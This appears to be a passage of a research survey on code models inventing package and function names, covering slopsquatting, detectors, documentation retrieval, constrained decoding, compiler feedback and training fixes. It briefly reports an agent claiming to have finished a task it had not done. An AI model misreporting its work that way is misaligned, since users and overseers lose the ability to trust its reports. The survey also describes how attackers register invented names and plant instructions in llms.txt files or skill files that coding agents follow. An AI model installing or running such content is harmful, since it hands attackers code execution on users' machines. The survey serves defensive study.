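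The type of prompt affects the rate of invented names more than the choice among these models does. On the Stack Overflow questions, 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions were invented, depending on the set of questions, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% on the prompts written by a language model. Hillah and colleagues found an even larger contrast with six models, only one of which, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also in Churilov's study. They found no invented imports in 1,134 answers to ordinary tasks from BigCodeBench, which mostly involve well-known libraries. The only apparent cases were `cv2` and `dateutil`, which are correct import names. They then wrote 100 prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries, and about 41% of the answers contained a name that didn't exist. A programmer who sticks to popular packages may therefore almost never see an invented one.

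### Names that every model invents

The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models, which makes these names more useful to an attacker than the typical invented name of 2024.

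Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the invented names from the same tutorials, which often call a package by its module name or an informal name. Others may come from applying a naming convention too broadly. For example, JavaScript programs can import `@ember/service`, but it is part of the main Ember package and nobody can install it separately.

An outsider can't register `@ember/service`, because the part before the slash is an npm *scope*, and only the scope's owner can publish packages under it. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented another scoped name, `@opentelemetry/auto`, in one answer. A program that requires that package will fail, but an outsider can't use the name for an attack.

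Four of the 16 npm names are in a protected scope, and the security company Socket judged the other 12 to be open to registration. PyPI also blocks some names. Its security team told Churilov that outsiders could register 41 of the names on an earlier version of the list, but did not say which. Measured rates of invented names therefore overstate what an attacker can use, though nobody has worked out by how much for the current list.

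### When the package exists but is the wrong one

A 200 response from the registry shows only that someone has registered the name. For example, Python programmers install `tabula-py` to extract tables from PDF files, but load it with `import tabula`. If an assistant recommends `pip install tabula`, a registry lookup will find a package with that name. But according to an answer to a Stack Overflow question by DanielHe, the command installs an old release from which `read_pdf` can't be imported. The advice is wrong even though the package exists and no attacker is involved.

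Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector meant to catch such cases. It looks up each package name on PyPI and flags the name if PyPI returns a 404 and no known alias explains it. If the name exists, a classifier examines it along with the package's metadata, such as the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. Raj and Sahu tested the detector on two open Llama models with 300 prompts, 105 of which they designed to provoke invented names.

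The detector flagged 179 of 823 package names. Half of the flagged names, including `faiss` and `tabula`, were registered on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would have caught only half of the hallucinations.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because many of the flagged names may have come from correct code. The detector collects names from import statements as well as install commands, and `import faiss` is correct if the programmer has installed `faiss-cpu`. The name it flagged most often, `pil`, is the import name of Pillow, a widely used image library. Six import names of real projects (`pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`) account for 54 of the 90 flags on registered names.

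The detector checks its table of import names only after a 404. Raj and Sahu chose this order for security. If the detector checked the table first and an attacker had registered `cv2`, it would accept the name as a known alias for `opencv-python` and let the attacker's package through. Churilov avoids most of this conflict by treating imports and install commands differently, since `import tabula` is consistent with the right package even though `pip install tabula` requests the wrong one.

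The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link supplied 82% of the classifier's signal, and a hand-written rule that used only these two facts did equally well. PyPI's public interface doesn't normally reveal the maintainers, so the classifier may flag small but legitimate packages, and an attacker can easily add a GitHub link. Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against an attacker who tried to evade it.

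Hillah and colleagues' detector, from June 2026, gives the probability that a package is a hallucination instead of a yes-or-no answer. A 404 yields about 98%. A package that exists but is less than 180 days old and names no author gets 30%, which is meant to prompt a person to look at it without blocking the installation. The 30% is the researchers' estimate, not a measured frequency.

Adding the metadata rules produced ten more flags, all for two recently registered packages that the prompts had mentioned by name. Precision fell from 95.6% to 91.5%, and recall stayed at 88.1%. Precision had to fall because the study counted every registered package as a correct answer. The researchers did not judge either package malicious, so the experiment doesn't show that the detector can catch an attack.

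Few of the packages that programmers install are malicious, so even a detector that seldom flags harmless packages would probably flag far more of them than malicious ones. Durnas recommends a more specific check of whether the publisher and registration date fit the package's description. A package described as an established tool is suspicious if its publisher is unknown and it was registered last week. Durnas adds that a high download count is weak evidence of safety, because malicious packages also get many downloads.

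### What attackers have done so far

Churilov has the best evidence on how often anyone registers invented names, partly because Churilov accidentally published some of them. In April 2026 Churilov privately sent PyPI and Socket the list of names that all five models had invented. A day later Churilov uploaded the list to a public repository, and it stayed public until November. If publication attracts attackers, the listed names should have gained more registrations than the unpublished names.

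Within about six months, people had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. The main test compared published names with similar unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. But the groups were so small that the study could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may have noticed the list, since the archive that held it had only 20 downloads. The result is therefore weak evidence that publishing such names is safe.

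A registration does not prove an attack, because researchers sometimes reserve names to protect them. Of the 25 new packages, one had carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. This 1% also matters for training methods that use the registry to label names as real or invented, because an invented name would be labeled real if an attacker registered it first.

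On these figures, the present risk in a single answer appears low. If an assistant invents a package in 3% of its answers and people have registered 1% of the invented names, about one answer in 3,000 would contain an invented name that has since been registered, assuming common and rare names are equally likely to be registered. Only some of those packages would be malicious. But an attacker could raise the risk considerably by registering a name that assistants invent very often, and an agent that installs packages all day gives the attacker many chances.

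At least 23 other names that the models suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had previously hosted malware. The registries had removed the malicious packages, and npm had put harmless placeholders under its 13 names. The models' suggestions don't show why the attackers chose those names, some of which may have been ordinary typosquats.

The same doubt applies to the cases that security companies report. Durnas describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`, a name that an assistant could easily generate in place of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas calls it a possible case of slopsquatting but acknowledges the attacker's intention can't be proved.

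A much larger campaign hit npm in August 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported nearly 800 malicious packages, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware said the names appeared to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated, so it is unclear whether any model had ever suggested them.

### How one invented name spread

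Better evidence shows that people and agents will install an invented package once it exists. In early 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models often recommended a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The real tool is part of the `huggingface_hub` package. Durnas reports that Lanyado registered the invented name and uploaded an empty package, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

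In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido did the same with `react-codeshift`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traces the name to a single change to a GitHub repository in October 2025. The change added 47 "skills", text files of instructions that coding agents follow for particular tasks. A language model had written them, apparently without human review. The model seems to have merged the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

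At least two of the files contained instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`. The `npx` command runs a JavaScript package, offering to download it first if it isn't on the computer. Other people copied the repository, and about 100 of them left the file where it was. One user put it into more than 30 projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name, 237 repositories contained it.

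Eriksen's package, which did nothing, had about 74 downloads on the first day. New packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from security scanners and sites that copy the registry, and then none. This one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files, although download counts don't show whether an agent or a person ran the command. The numbers are small and nobody was harmed, but an attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on those machines.

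By then, the mistake could spread without a model repeating it, because it was already in the files. People can also start the same problem without a model. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen found that a project's official documentation named a package that nobody had registered. A registry lookup in October 2025 would have shown that `react-codeshift` was unregistered. The same lookup now returns 200 because Eriksen has registered a placeholder.

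This attack can also work outside package registries. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that models gave a non-existent address in up to 85% of cases when asked to copy a popular code repository, and in up to 100% when asked to install a skill. They also found that instructions planted at such addresses could make several coding assistants run an attacker's commands.

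## Giving the model the specification or documentation to read

Telling a model which library version a project uses hardly helps if the model never learned what changed in that version. Retrieval supplies the missing facts by searching a specification or manual for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input before it answers.

### From a question to a cited clause

Suppose a programmer asks whether `prices.sort()` puts an array of numbers in ascending order, and wants the answer to come from the JavaScript standard. Sending the whole standard with every question would be slow and expensive, so a program first cuts it into passages. Clauses are a natural unit, and each passage needs a label with its clause number, title and edition.

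The program then indexes the passages so that it can search them quickly. One common method, BM25, matches words. A passage scores higher the more often it contains the words of the question, and rare words count for more than common ones. Another method uses a separate model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare a question's list *q* with a passage's list *p*, the program computes their cosine similarity:

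```
similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)
```

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line adjusts for their magnitudes. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

Finally, the program puts the best few passages, often five, into the prompt with the question and an instruction to cite the clause that supports the answer. A good answer would be "no", citing steps 5 and 6 of `CompareArrayElements`, which convert the elements to strings. The programmer can then check the answer against the standard. Software can confirm that the cited clause exists and contains any words the model quotes, but checking automatically whether the clause supports the claim is harder.

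Language standards are hard to search because the answer is often spread over several clauses. This question needs four:

| Clause | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| `Array.prototype.sort` | Names `CompareArrayElements` as the way to compare elements |
| `CompareArrayElements` | Converts elements to strings if there is no comparison function |
| `ToString` | Turns the number 10 into "10" |
| `IsLessThan` | Puts "10" before "9" |

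A search for "sort numbers ascending" should find the first clause, but it is unlikely to find `IsLessThan`, which applies to any two values. If the search returns only the first clause, the model has to fill in the rest from memory, which retrieval was meant to avoid. The program can reduce this problem by adding the clauses that a retrieved passage refers to. Those clauses refer to others in turn, so the program has to limit how many references it follows.

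The search can also return the wrong `sort`. JavaScript's typed arrays, which hold numbers of one fixed type, have a `sort` method that does compare elements as numbers, so `new Float64Array([10, 9, 1]).sort()` gives 1, 9, 10. A model that received only the clause for typed arrays might wrongly answer "yes" and cite a genuine passage.

Editions cause a similar problem because neighbouring editions share most of their text but can differ on the point in question, such as the order of equal elements. The program should therefore select the edition before it searches, rather than rely on the similarity score to find the right one.

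Library documentation is usually easier to search, since each function tends to have its own page. Most of the controlled experiments have used it.

### Rare and common library calls

Retrieving documentation can help a model with unfamiliar functions and make it worse at familiar ones. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured both effects in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), using CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each need one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. They counted how often each function appears in a large public collection of code, and classed functions with at most 10 appearances as rare and those with more than 100 as common. To check an answer, they created an empty function with the correct list of arguments and tested whether the model's call fitted it. This test covers names and required arguments, but not whether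 the values make sense.

These are the shares of valid calls by GPT-4o:

| | Rare | Medium | Common | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.6% | 78.7% | 93.7% | 66.4% |
| Always one page | 47.9% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 51.5% |
| A page only when needed | 55.4% | 82.0% | 94.2% | 74.6% |

The large drop on common calls occurred because the researchers had set their search tool to find the right page only half the time, and a wrong page often led GPT-4o to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without documentation. For StarCoder2-3B, a much smaller model, the tool had to find the right page more than 80% of the time before documentation stopped hurting performance on common calls.

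In the last row, the model first writes a call without help. The software fetches a page only if the function isn't in an index of real functions, or if the model gave some part of the name a probability below 0.8. GPT-4o received a page for 3% of the common calls and 51% of the rare ones. With the index check alone, StarCoder2-3B got 36.0% of the rare calls right, compared with 46.1% when it always received a page, partly because it sometimes picked a function that existed but was the wrong one.

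*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested ten ordinary search tools on several kinds of programming problem, using a score that reaches 100 when the right documents are at the top of the results. One tool, BM25, scored 98.6 or more at finding the solutions to simple exercises, but only 5.2 and 6.7 at finding the library pages needed for two sets of Python tasks, DS-1000 and ODEX. The best scores by any tool for those pages were 33.1 and 37.1. These scores are probably low because the tasks describe a goal in everyday words while the pages describe functions.

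Even when Wang and colleagues supplied the right pages, GPT-4o did slightly worse on DS-1000 than without them (51.2% against 52.7%) and about the same on ODEX. Both benchmarks mostly use popular libraries. On the ODEX problems involving the 20 least-used libraries, GPT-4o's score rose from 20.7% to 27.6%. All the reported percentages fit a set of 29 problems, so the gain would be only two problems, which is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. But it is consistent with the pattern in CloudAPIBench.

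How a program splits up documents also affects the model's score. StarCoder2-7B solved 31.7% of simple exercises with no documents and 17.7% with whole pages of library documentation. It solved 32.9% when the program split the pages into shorter passages before searching them. Passages of 200 to 800 tokens generally worked best.

### Using a wrong draft as the search query

When a model invents a function name, it often resembles the real one, so it can be a better search query than the original request. *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) uses invented names to search for functions in a programmer's own project, which the model can't have learned about if the code is private.

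In their example, the function `search` must return the documents most relevant to a keyword. The model sorts them by `x.score`, which doesn't exist. If the tool searches the project using the unfinished code as the query, it finds `find_by_keyword`, which the code already uses. If it uses the model's wrong draft as the query instead, it finds `relevance(document, keyword)`, the function the programmer needs. The tool adds that signature to the prompt, and the model tries again.

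In tests on Python projects, this led CodeGen 2.5 to call 13.4% of project functions exactly as the original programmer had, up from 8.3%. Eghbali and Pradel made the tasks hard by leaving out any that the models already solved exactly. Search was again a weak point. In samples of 20 tasks per model, with 22 to 25 calls per sample, the tool put the right function into the prompt only three to six times. In a separate experiment on JavaScript tests, using the drafts increased the average number of passing tests from 64.8 to 76.4.

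### Newer models and newer functions

These models are old, and today's models were trained on far more libraries. *Agent-Diff* (2026) shows that documentation still helped models from 2025, mainly with functions newer than their training data. It gave nine models 224 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and organising files, in copies of Slack, Google Calendar, Box and the project tracker Linear. The software compared each service's data before and after the task, so an agent couldn't pass by claiming success. Any unexpected change also counted as a failure.

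The average pass rate rose by 7.0 percentage points, from about 60%, when the prompt included the relevant service's documentation. A second score, which gives more weight to complicated tasks, rose by only 2.4 points, and that gain may be due to chance. When the prompt included documentation for all four services, the second score hardly changed overall and fell by 4.0 points on Linear.

Box introduced "hubs", a way to group files, in July 2025, after the training of most of the models had ended, which created a natural experiment. Documentation raised scores on hub tasks by 19.0 points but on other Box tasks by only 3.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 31.9 points on the hub tasks and lost 1.0 on the others. In one hub task without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature called collections, got no useful response and then reported that it had finished. With the documentation, it made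 the right calls and checked the result.

Fine-tuning a model on the facts is the main alternative to retrieval. Yang and colleagues compared the two on 200 of their CodeSimpleQA questions, half about material from before 2024 and half about newer material. Retrieval scored 71.0 on the older questions and 68.0 on the newer ones, while a model fine-tuned on about 66 million questions and answers scored 42.0 and 24.0. The researchers conclude that retrieval is better for documentation that changes often and fine-tuning for stable concepts, but retrieval scored higher on both sets of questions. The results do show that the fine-tuned model falls further behind when the material is new.

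### Prose, examples, signatures and rules

Documentation usually contains a description, a list of arguments and some examples. Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B different parts of the correct documentation page. It made valid calls 41.8% of the time without any documentation, 53.2% with the description and 86.8% with the list of arguments. The whole page raised this only to 88.8% and took 13 times as many tokens as the list. Their scoring favours argument lists because it checks little besides the arguments.

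Examples seemed more important in an experiment that ran the code. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested four models on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. Each model had to complete a program with one call that produced a given output. For the Ibis library, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B succeeded on 23.0% of the tasks without documentation, 67.0% with five pages found by BM25, and 87.6% with the right page alone. Removing the examples from the pages lowered its success rate with five pages from 66–82% to 22–39% across the four libraries. Much of that drop occurred because BM25 relied on the code in the examples to find the right page.

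The main experiment made examples look too useful, however, because each task came from the example on the function's own page. A model could often copy the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore ran another test on 133 functions, with an example that differed from the task. This time the models always received the right page:

| Model | No page | Full page | Page without its example | Example only |
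|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |

All four models did at least as well without the example, and the two weaker ones did much better. When given the example, they often copied it without adjusting for differences in the task. It is reasonable to index the examples, because they help the search, but to include either several different ones in the prompt or none.

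Giving the model solved problems may also help. On ODEX, GPT-4o scored 44.6% with nothing extra, 49.2% with solutions to other programming problems, 47.6% with library documentation and 40.3% with Stack Overflow posts. Small differences in these scores probably mean little, since the pages Wang and colleagues picked by hand gave a lower score (44.2%) than the pages the search tool found.

None of these experiments tested behaviour claims like the one about `sort()`. Its signature shows that the comparison function is optional but not what happens without one, and an example that sorts names wouldn't show that numbers can end up in the wrong order. The model needs the sentence or algorithm step that specifies comparison as strings. Formal rules state such behaviour most exactly, but on PLSemanticsBench they helped reasoning models with short programs and made little difference on longer ones.

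A model often doesn't need a description of a project's own code if the code is readable. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a description helped a small model only when it stated an intention or a requirement that the code didn't show. The evidence on such requirements comes from three small codebases written for the test.

### How agents look things up

Many current assistants can look up documentation themselves, but only if the model writes a request, such as a search query, a web address or a command to open a file. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there and can search again with a better query, much as De-Hallucinator does.

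*Agent-Diff* put the documentation in the prompt, so it can't show how often agents would have looked for it. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, studied the logs of 557 real coding sessions, which contained 94,813 actions. Only 3,033 of these involved documentation in the project's files. Of those, 60.5% concerned instruction files for agents or the agents' own notes and plans, and 1.3%, or about 40 actions, concerned reference pages for functions.

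The logs didn't cover websites that agents opened or descriptions inside source code, so agents may have consulted reference material far more often than the logs show. Nobody had checked by hand how the software classified the documents. Still, some results are discouraging for anyone who hopes agents will verify their claims unprompted. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly used documentation to check its code. Only 7.5% of the interactions with documentation followed a failure. Agents were also less likely than usual to run tests soon after reading a document, even after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work.

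### When retrieval goes wrong

A model can still fail when the search finds the right passage if it also returns a plausible wrong one. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the search returned the pages for both `starts_with` and `ends_with`, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B wrongly used `ends_with`. It solved the same task when it received only the right page. Stricter filtering would help in this case but increase the risk of leaving out the right page.

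Models sometimes misuse a correct passage even when it is the only one they are given. None of the four models could correctly call `ewm_std`, a function with eight arguments, although the page's example showed the argument they needed. De-Hallucinator's published example contains a similar error. The line added to the prompt is `relevance(document, keyword)`, but the completion marked as correct reverses the arguments and calls `relevance(keyword, doc)`. Both arguments are strings, so a type checker wouldn't detect the error.

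A documentation page for the wrong version of a library can be hard to detect, because everything in it may be correct for another version. The project's files usually record which release of the library it uses, and a program can restrict the search to that release. If the agent searches the web instead, it will often find the newest page. Reading the installed library's source code avoids the problem, at least for names and arguments.

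The documentation may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues deliberately introduced errors to test their effect on models. When they put a false prefix on the function names in the examples, the success rate of GPT-4o-mini fell by 37% in relative terms, but that of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B fell by only 5%. Adding an invented argument to the descriptions caused relative drops of only 2% to 6%, probably because the examples showed that the call worked without it. Models can therefore work around some documentation errors if they have other evidence, either on the same page or from training, but they may have neither for an unfamiliar package name.

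### Documentation that names unclaimed packages

Some websites now publish a file called llms.txt for language models. Common Crawl explains that it contains a title, a short summary of the site and an annotated list of important pages. It is meant to save a model from working through the site's ordinary pages. Many sites also publish a longer version, llms-full.txt.

In August 2026 researchers announced that some of these files directed agents to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) attributes the work to a stealth startup in Israel, and *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) names the researcher Alon Hertz. The researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and the 500 largest US companies,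 and found 8,265 of the files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, contained at least one unregistered package or domain name. Heaton reports that the 120 files included 227 install commands.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when someone installed them. Within an hour, they received a response from one of the 500 largest companies. A few dozen more followed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The packages recorded which program started each installation, and the researchers identified Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

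Here an agent could go wrong by copying its source faithfully, whereas in slopsquatting the model invents the package name. The names in the source may have been typos, names of packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned, or names invented by a model that helped write the documentation.

The experiment shows that agents will install such packages, but not how often, because the reports don't give the number of agents that read the files and installed nothing. A record of which program ran an install command also doesn't prove which document the command came from. Most llms.txt files seem to have few readers. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 28% of the domains it studied had one, and that 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. But among the named AI tools that fetched them, Claude Code was the second most frequent.

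webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) points out that the llms.txt specification has no provision for signing a file or checking its integrity, and that none of the 110 files in its own survey had a signature or checksum. Signatures would help against an intruder who altered a file. They wouldn't have prevented this problem, because a company can sign a file that contains its own mistake.

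TechRadar suggests that companies remove the dead references and that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to execute. A site's owner can find dead references automatically by looking up every package and domain in its documentation, and should repeat the check because a name can lapse later. Changing how agents treat documentation is harder, because users often want them to install what a manual recommends. An agent could still ask for approval before installing a package that the project has never used.

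## Blocking and training away false claims with a checker

A model can have the right documentation in its prompt and still write a function name that doesn't appear there. A checker can intervene more directly by blocking the name while the model is writing, or by reporting the error afterwards so that the model can fix it. It can also supply labels for training a model not to produce such names.

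### Blocking tokens during generation

In constrained decoding, software checks the model's possible next tokens at each step, removes those that can't lead to a valid program and chooses among the rest.

Suppose a model is writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and is about to misspell `prices.sort()` as `prices.srot()`. For simplicity, assume each token is one letter. The model has written `prices.s`, and arrays have five methods that start with "s": `shift`, `slice`, `some`, `sort` and `splice`. The next letter must be "h", "l", "o" or "p". If the model gives "r" a probability of 60%, "o" 30% and "l" 10%, the software prevents the misspelling by setting "r" to zero, and scales the other two up to 75% and 25%. If the model then picks "o", the software allows only "m" or "r" next.

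The result is worse if the model tries to call a method that doesn't exist, such as `prices.sortNumbers()`. The software blocks the "N", and the model will probably finish with `prices.sort()`, which compiles without an error but puts 10 before 9. Without the block, the compiler would have rejected the program and the programmer would have noticed the mistake.

A practical tool must not only look up names but also decide whether an unfinished program can still become a valid one. Mündler, He and colleagues built such a tool for a large part of TypeScript (*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, 2025). In one of their examples, the model CodeLlama 34B has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a string. Without the tool, the model continues with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The tool searches for operations that turn a number into a string,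 finds `.toString()` and lets the model continue with it.

They tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote functions from a description, constrained decoding reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by 75% on one benchmark and 52% on another. About 94% of the compile errors were type errors, so blocking only syntax errors would have prevented far fewer failures. The number of correct programs rose by only 3.5%, and generation took 39% to 52% longer.

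Any harm to correctness from constrained decoding would not show up in these figures. The tool doesn't cover all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that already compiled and used constrained decoding only to replace those that didn't. A program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so replacing it can't lower the score.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tool to the same six models from the start of every program. The models did significantly better without the tool in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without it and 72.3% with it.

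The main reason was that the tool rejects some valid code, such as a call to a function that the program defines further down. In one case, a model had written `is`, the start of `isPalindrome`, a helper function it would have defined later. The tool blocked this name, so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong results. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. The tool would have rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints and that compiled.

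Constrained decoding helped when the checker accepted everything valid. Biagiola and colleagues showed this with TOML, a configuration file format with much simpler rules than TypeScript. The gain was 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. For a language like TypeScript, it seems best to let the model write freely and use constraints only when the result doesn't compile, as Mündler and colleagues in effect did.

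Letting the software go back a few tokens can also help. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example of a model that has to compute the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that release, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Ordinary constrained decoding allows `matrix_`, because some real names start that way, and then blocks `rank`. The model can't switch to `linalg` without going back, so `matrix_power` becomes the most likely result, at 57.70%.

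AdapTrack detects that the model put nearly all the probability after `matrix_` on a name that doesn't exist. It then lowers the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the model usually starts again with something else. On completions taken from real code, Li and colleagues report up to 38.93% more correct function names than with ordinary constrained decoding.

Results for calls to web services are also mixed. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), blocking invalid calls made every model more accurate on synthetic tasks, but on tasks from real code, 6 of 23 models got worse at writing whole calls. The paper recommends the method unconditionally, but it would be safer to test it on a particular model before adopting it.

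### Allowing only registered package names

Package names suit constrained decoding unusually well because a registry lists them all. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores the 706,618 names on PyPI in a structure for quickly looking up which characters can follow any partial name. It uses this structure only when the model is writing an install command. For example, it stops a model from finishing `pip install google-protobuf`, because `google-protobuf` is a plausible name but isn't on PyPI.

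In tests with five small open models, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages they recommended were invented. PackMonitor reduced this to zero, as its design ensures, but responses took 7% to 28% longer. The models' HumanEval scores didn't change, but HumanEval is a weak test for side effects because its short exercises give a model little reason to write an install command.

The guarantee is narrow because a model can still invent a name in an import statement or an explanation. A model blocked from naming a package that doesn't exist may instead name an unrelated one that does. Liu and colleagues counted invented names but not wrong choices among real ones. The software will also allow an invented name if an attacker registered it before someone downloaded the list. Miranda-Pena and colleagues' grammar of library functions can constrain decoding in a similar way.

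All these methods need access to the model's token probabilities, so programmers who use a closed model over the internet usually can't add them.

### Sending errors back to the model

The more common approach, which works with any model, is to wait until the code is finished, run the compiler and put its error messages into the next prompt. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this approach on seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The models translated C libraries into Rust, or wrote small Rust programs using library functions that had recently changed. They had up to 15 or 20 attempts, depending on the task.

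| Feedback | Doesn't compile | Passes the tests | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 26.4% | None |
| After each finished attempt | 20.7% | 59.5% | 233 seconds |
| Also while the model writes | 13.1% | 63.0% | 135 seconds |

These are averages over all the models and both tasks, and the test column is calculated from the individual results. Compiler feedback more than doubled the share of programs that passed the tests, a far larger effect than type-constrained decoding had. But the Rust tasks left more room for improvement, because most first attempts failed to compile.

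The method in the last row requires compiling an unfinished program. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues wrote a tool that closes the open brackets and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. They designed it so that any error the compiler then reports should come from the model's own code. Unlike in constrained decoding, the model receives the error message and starts again, so it can change earlier lines. In the median case, the tool reported an error 3 lines after the mistake, compared with 89 lines for a compiler that had to wait for the finished file.

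Invented names often take longer to catch, because the tool has to accept a call to an unknown function that the model might define further down. In the slowest quarter of detections, 90.5% of the errors involved unresolved names or missing functions and methods. Accepting these calls avoids the mistake that made the TypeScript tool reject valid code.

Compiling is a much lower standard than being correct. With both kinds of feedback, only 2.6% of Opus 4.8's translations failed to compile, but 37.7% failed their tests. More rounds with the compiler would do little to fix the programs that already compile.

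Agents can also run the project's tests, but this takes more tokens and time and may help less than expected. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents try to fix 200 bugs with and without permission to run project code. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, the combined fix rate was only 1.25 percentage points lower without permission, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without running code, Claude Code also used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long. Some test runs are plainly wasteful. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently as it tried to diagnose two errors.

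However, the agents in the restricted condition could still run simple one-line Python commands. The experiment removed the project's own tests and dependencies, so it doesn't show that agents would do as well if they couldn't check facts about the language. Such checks are also much cheaper than a full test suite. An assistant can find out how JavaScript sorts numbers with one command:

```
node -e "console.log([10, 9, 1].sort())"
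```

If the assistant runs this before answering, the output will contradict the false claim, though only because the input is a revealing one.

### Training a model to stop inventing packages

Blocking and repair add work to every answer. Training a model against a checker instead does this work before release or during an update. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) did this for package names, checking them against PyPI.

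The method starts with 20 programming tasks that make the model invent packages. The model writes code for each one and then answers questions about which packages the code requires. Software looks up every name in a copy of the PyPI index and divides the answer's tokens into valid names, invented names and everything else. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and keeps the remaining tokens close to what the model would have written without it. The model then rewords tasks that no longer lead to invented names, and the cycle repeats.

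The training minimises a weighted sum:

```
loss = 1.00 × L(valid names)
     + 1.25 × S(invented names)
     + 1.00 × L(other tokens)
```

*L* is the ordinary training loss, which falls as a token becomes more probable. *S* does the opposite. If *p* is the current probability of an invented name and *p₀* is its probability in the original model, then in the simplest case (with the method's strength setting at 1):

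```
S = log(1 + p / p₀)
```

At the start *p* equals *p₀*, so *S* is log 2, or about 0.69. Once the name is a tenth as likely as before, *S* is only about 0.10, so lowering the probability further gains little. Gradient ascent, an older method, has no such limit and can damage other abilities if training goes on too long.

Spracklen and colleagues added the third term because their first version failed. That version left the other tokens out of the training, and the model became much worse at coding and sometimes generated text without stopping.

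| | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 16B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names before | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| Invented names after | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Average coding score before | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| Average coding score after | 68.6% | 73.2% |

This is much better than the fine-tuning in the 2024 study, which reduced invented names about as much but halved a similar model's coding score. Gradient ascent preserved coding ability on both models, but 7.2% and 13.8% of the names were still invented.

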